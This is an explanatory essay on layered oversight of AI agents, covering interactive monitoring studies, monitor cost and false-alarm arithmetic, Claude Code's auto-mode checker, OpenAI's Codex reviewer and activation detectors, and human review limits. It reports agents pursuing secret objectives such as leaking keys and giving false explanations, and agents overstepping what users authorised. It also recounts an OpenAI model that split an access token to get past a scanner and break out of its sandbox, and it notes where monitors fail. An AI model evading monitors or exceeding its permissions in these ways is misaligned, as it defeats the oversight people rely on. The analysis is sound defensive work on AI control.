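The monitors in METR's tests read the log and gave a verdict. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let the monitor question the agent while it worked, but not stop it or give it instructions. Five agents did ten tasks involving email, banking, travel and files, each with a secret objective such as leaking a password-like key.

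When the agents expected live oversight but nobody questioned them, they completed the secret objective in 46.0% of runs. This fell to 20.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 questioned them freely about what they had done. Stock questions such as "Why is this step useful?" had almost no effect, so the monitor probably has to notice something specific. It also has to keep asking questions, since in a separate experiment the agents completed the objective 51.3% of the time with no questions, 44.0% after a single question and 21.3% when the questions continued.

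Shan and colleagues compared three monitors. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The table shows the reduction in completed secret objectives, in percentage points, for the four agents that have index scores. An asterisk marks the six pairings in which the monitor had a lower index score than the agent.

| Monitor (index score) | Agent: GPT-4.1 (136.2) | Agent: DeepSeek V4 Flash (146.9) | Agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (152.8) | Agent: Gemini 3.6 Flash (155.2) |
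|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (134.3) | 3.3* | 30.0* | 10.0* | 10.0* |
| Gemini 3 Flash (152.3) | 16.7 | 50.0 | 13.3* | 13.3* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (157.6) | 6.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

Questioning reduced misconduct in all six pairings with a weaker monitor, by an average of 13.3 points (margin of error 3.9 to 23.9). The average reduction was 27.2 points in the six pairings with a stronger monitor, but the individual pairings suggest that the capability gap doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4.1-mini had a large effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scores 12.6 points above it, while Opus had a small effect on GPT-4.1, which scores 21.4 points below it. Part of the reason may be that some agents rarely completed the secret objective even without questioning, leaving the monitor less to prevent.

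Averaged over the same four agents, the reductions were 24.2 points with Opus as the monitor, 23.3 with Gemini 3 Flash and 13.3 with GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well as Opus, even though two of the agents scored above it. This is consistent with a competence threshold between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, above which more general ability adds little. With only three monitors and ten tasks, the pattern could also be due to chance.

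Gemini 3 Flash is much better value on these results, because its tokens cost about a tenth as much as Opus's. It asked about twice as many questions, though, and the worker must use tokens to answer them. Letting either monitor ask questions freely also seemed to lower the agents' scores on honest work by 8 or 9 points, although these losses could be due to chance. When Opus asked only if it expected to learn something, the loss was about 3 points, and agents still completed only 29.3% of the secret objectives.

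Here too, questioning worked better when monitors could read the agents' reasoning. Averaged over the monitors, it reduced misconduct by 12.7 points when the monitor saw only actions and by 24.0 points when it also saw the reasoning. The agents wrote this reasoning because their instructions asked for it, so it may reveal less than the private reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

Shan and colleagues found that a monitor's questions reduced misconduct by 18 to 21 points even when agents were instructed to hide the secret objective or allowed to give false explanations. Few agents admitted the objective under these conditions, and the agents' answers didn't consistently help a later reviewer identify which runs had one. A weak monitor might therefore prevent misconduct by questioning an agent, even if it couldn't prove the misconduct.

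The questions' effect depends on who the agent thinks is asking. When they appeared to come from an intern, they prevented 9 to 13 points less misconduct. An agent that had learned to ignore a weak monitor might not change its behaviour at all. The questions also come after each action, so they can't prevent harm from a single irreversible step.

### Capability gap or threshold

Whether a weak monitor is good enough probably depends on what it has to do. Recognising a plain statement of intent takes a certain level of reading ability, however capable the worker is. Working out the purpose of a series of harmless-looking actions is more like a contest between the two models, as in the rating model of oversight. Let v be the share of misconduct that the worker's reasoning states plainly, r the chance that the monitor recognises such a statement, and a the chance that it detects the remaining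 misconduct in other ways. The monitor then catches

v × r + (1 − v) × a

Suppose a weak monitor catches 95% of the misconduct that the reasoning reveals (r = 0.95) and 30% of the misconduct that it doesn't (a = 0.30), while a strong monitor catches 99% and 70%. If the reasoning reveals 90% of misconduct, the weak monitor catches 89% overall and the strong one 96%. If it reveals only 30%, they catch 50% and 79%. The stronger monitor therefore helps much more when the reasoning reveals less, provided that the actions contain evidence it can use. When they don't, as in some of METR's runs, a is close to zero for both monitors.

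Baker and colleagues' result fits the first case, since GPT-4o did very well at monitoring a much stronger programming model that stated its tricks in its reasoning. METR's results with hidden reasoning fit the second, but they don't prove that the capability gap itself matters. If better monitors always catch more and better agents always escape more, the ratio of their capabilities will predict detection even if the two effects differ in size. A cleaner test would be to make both models more capable while keeping the ratio the same, and check whether the catch rate changes.

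A builder also can't assume that v will stay the same when the worker changes. In late 2025, OpenAI found that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. By November 2026 it was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also improve their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect signs of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

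In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute similarly found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI says Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to, though probably only on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A builder who replaces Sol with Astra may therefore get a worker that misbehaves less often, but whose misconduct is harder for a weak monitor to catch.

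## Monitors in layers: a cheap first check, a strong second check and a human

A builder who doubts that a weak monitor can follow a strong worker doesn't have to run a strong monitor on every action. A cheap monitor can check every action and send only the suspicious ones to a stronger model, which sends any it also flags to a person. This resembles Garicano's hierarchy, where experts see only the problems that workers can't solve, and Sah and Stiglitz's two checkers in series.

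### What two checks cost and catch

Let b be the share of actions that are bad. The first check flags a share d₁ of the bad actions and a share f₁ of the good ones, so it escalates

e = b × d₁ + (1 − b) × f₁

The builder pays c₁ to run the first check on every action, and c₂ to run the second check on each escalated one. The expected cost per action is

c₁ + e × c₂

If the cheap check costs a fiftieth as much as the strong one and escalates 5% of actions, the pair costs 7% as much as running the strong check on every action. Even if the cheap check escalates 30%, the pair costs only 32% as much.

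A bad action reaches the human only if both checks flag it. If the second check flags a share d₂ of the bad actions that it sees, the share that both layers catch is

d₁ × d₂

The two monitors together can therefore never catch more bad actions than the first one flags. If the cheap monitor catches 60% of bad actions, the total stays at 60% even if the second monitor is perfect, and if a worker can get past the cheap monitor, the strong one never checks its actions. A builder can reduce this risk by setting the cheap monitor to flag more actions and by sending the strong monitor a random sample of the actions that the cheap one cleared.

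### How false alarms fill the queue

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad. The cheap monitor costs $0.001 per action, catches 95% of bad actions and flags 5% of good ones. The strong monitor costs $0.05 per action, catches 90% and flags 2%. A person takes five minutes to check an alarm, which costs $5. These numbers are invented, and the table is based on the assumption that the two monitors err independently.

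| Monitors before the human | Bad actions reaching the human | False alarms | Human hours per day | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap only | 9.5 | 5,000 | 417 | $25,145 |
| Strong only | 9.0 | 2,000 | 167 | $15,044 |
| Cheap, then strong | 8.6 | 100 | 9 | $893 |

Using both monitors together would cut the number of people the company needs to read alarms from more than 20, with either monitor alone, to about one. The company would miss less than one extra bad action a day. But only one alarm in 13 is real, even though each monitor looks accurate by itself.

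The odds show why. Among the alarms, the number of bad actions for each good one is

b/(1 − b) × d₁/f₁ × d₂/f₂

The odds of misconduct start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the first monitor multiplies them by 19 and an alarm from the second multiplies them by 45, which brings them to only about 1 to 12. If misconduct were ten times rarer, the queue would still contain about 100 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 118 would be real.

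Human review accounts for about 60% of the cost of the layered arrangement. A second monitor that flagged 1% of good actions instead of 2% would save $250 a day in human time. That is about what the second layer costs, so the builder could pay twice as much per check and break even. This is a good reason to put a very capable model in the second layer, where it reads only 5% of the actions.

Much of this saving disappears if both monitors tend to flag the same harmless actions. If the second monitor flagged 20% of the harmless actions that the first one escalated, the human would face 1,000 false alarms and 84 hours of reading a day.

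Real auditors also raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two real ones, so 40% of the alarms were real. If reward hacking were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 16 would be real.

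### Claude Code's permission checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had turned the prompts off. In "auto mode", a model makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. The model checks every other action before it runs, including commands, web requests and the creation of new workers.

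At launch the checker was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Opus 4.6, which users could choose as the worker. In the first stage, the checker answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. The second check's added strength therefore comes from reasoning rather than from a stronger model. It costs less than a fresh check because nearly all of its input is cached.

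Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 of its employees' real actions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Good actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage dismisses about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the real ones. This is a good trade if interruptions are very disruptive, but less so if a single missed action could delete a production database. The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

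In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. A checker that is better at programming might not help much, because the hard part is judging what the user meant.

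The checker sees the user's messages and the worker's actions, but not the worker's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed these so that the worker couldn't talk the checker into approving something, and found that including them made the checker worse at detecting overeager actions. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the worker's reasoning. But the worker in their study often stated that it was cheating, whereas an overeager worker believes it is helping and gives persuasive reasons. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

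Teams of agents need an extra check because workers get their instructions from the supervisor, and a checker that watches only a worker would treat anything the supervisor asked for as the user's wish. Claude Code therefore also checks the instructions when the supervisor hands them over, while the user's own request is still visible. When the worker finishes, the checker reviews the worker's full history and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem. This gives some protection against an untrustworthy supervisor.

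Most false alarms never reach a person. A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). In late October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Before the August launch, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the checker with synthetic misconduct, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Most of the improvement came from giving the checker more information, such as whether a code repository was public, so better information can apparently partly make up for using a less capable model.

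### OpenAI's checks on its coding agents

OpenAI has a similar check for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. The sandbox is the first layer and costs almost nothing per action. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a separate agent first decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It was therefore probably close in ability to the workers it checked at the time. They found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

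In their example from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer read the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. If a person needs 30 seconds per request, the reviewer cuts the human's work from six hours for all 720 requests to a minute and a half for 3.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the agent reads) in three categories of attack. That rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and data tampering, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. These rates are higher than the 83% of real overeager actions that Anthropic's checker caught, but synthetic cases may be easier. Anthropic's checker also had a higher rate on synthetic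 leaks, catching 94.3%.

Checking one action at a time can't stop a worker that spreads misconduct over several harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internally used model that could work for very long periods. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran.

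OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the work and ask the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It did not report a detection rate.

By August 2026, OpenAI had added layers underneath that use less computation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. The detectors escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computation and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in late October, lists four automated layers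 before the human response: the detectors, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

The detectors' advantage over a cheap monitor that reads text is that they might pick up something the worker doesn't write down. But they need access to the model's internal activity. A builder who rents a model by the token doesn't have that access, so has to use a cheap text monitor as the first layer.

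OpenAI estimates that all this monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it covers. The August article doesn't name the models that investigate or give error rates, so readers can't use it to compare the strength of those models with that of the workers.

Unlike the permission checks, these layers mostly act after the fact. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a problem. For the most serious alerts, its staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour, which is how long the long-running model needed to find a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds a faster way to intervene in research, where OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens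 the delay after someone decides to act, but not the time they need to decide.

### The human as the last layer

People are poor at reviewing long series of routine requests, so the human is not necessarily the strongest checker. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

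The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But ordinary users also approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. A builder with little time for human review should perhaps use it on the supervisor's plan.

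The test also shows how much the arrangement of the layers matters. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding a human review of every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a tester had had to confirm each of auto mode's blocks, the two together would have stopped only 13%, so letting a human overrule the monitor makes oversight worse when the human approves by reflex.

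Human reviewers will probably do better if they see fewer, more suspicious cases. Research presented at ICLR 2026 found that sending them only the cases a monitor had flagged improved detection at a low false positive rate. But reviewers may go back to approving by reflex if nearly all the flagged cases turn out to be harmless. OpenAI deliberately gave up some detection to reduce false alarms when it trained a code-review model, because people stop using a check that is slow or often wrong.

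Serious incidents can also produce more text than people can read. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, or about $300 per transcript, and still doubted whether the models' findings were reliable. The team depended on the layer of models below it, much as Williamson's owner depends on managers.

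### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people supervise robots call the number of machines one person can handle the "fan-out". They estimate it from how long a machine can run unattended and how long a person needs to get it going again:

fan-out = 1 + (unattended time / attention time)

If each robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can handle five robots, because they can attend to the other four while the first one runs.

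The formula gives another way to measure the benefit of a second check. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute, and every false alarm stops it until a person has spent five minutes reviewing the alarm. Claude Code's first stage has a false positive rate of 8.5%, so a false alarm would come about every 12 minutes and one person could supervise three agents. With both stages, the rate falls to 0.4%, so a false alarm would come every 250 minutes and the same person could supervise 51 agents.

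Agents also need help with the work itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* cites OpenAI's finding that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If each agent runs for six hours between 15-minute interventions, one person can handle 25 agents, or nine if each runs for only two hours. These are upper limits, because several agents may need help at once and a person takes time to remember what each one was doing.

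Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep working, not how many the person can oversee. Like the span in Garicano's model, it rises when problems go unnoticed, so choosing monitors by fan-out alone would favor one that flags nothing.
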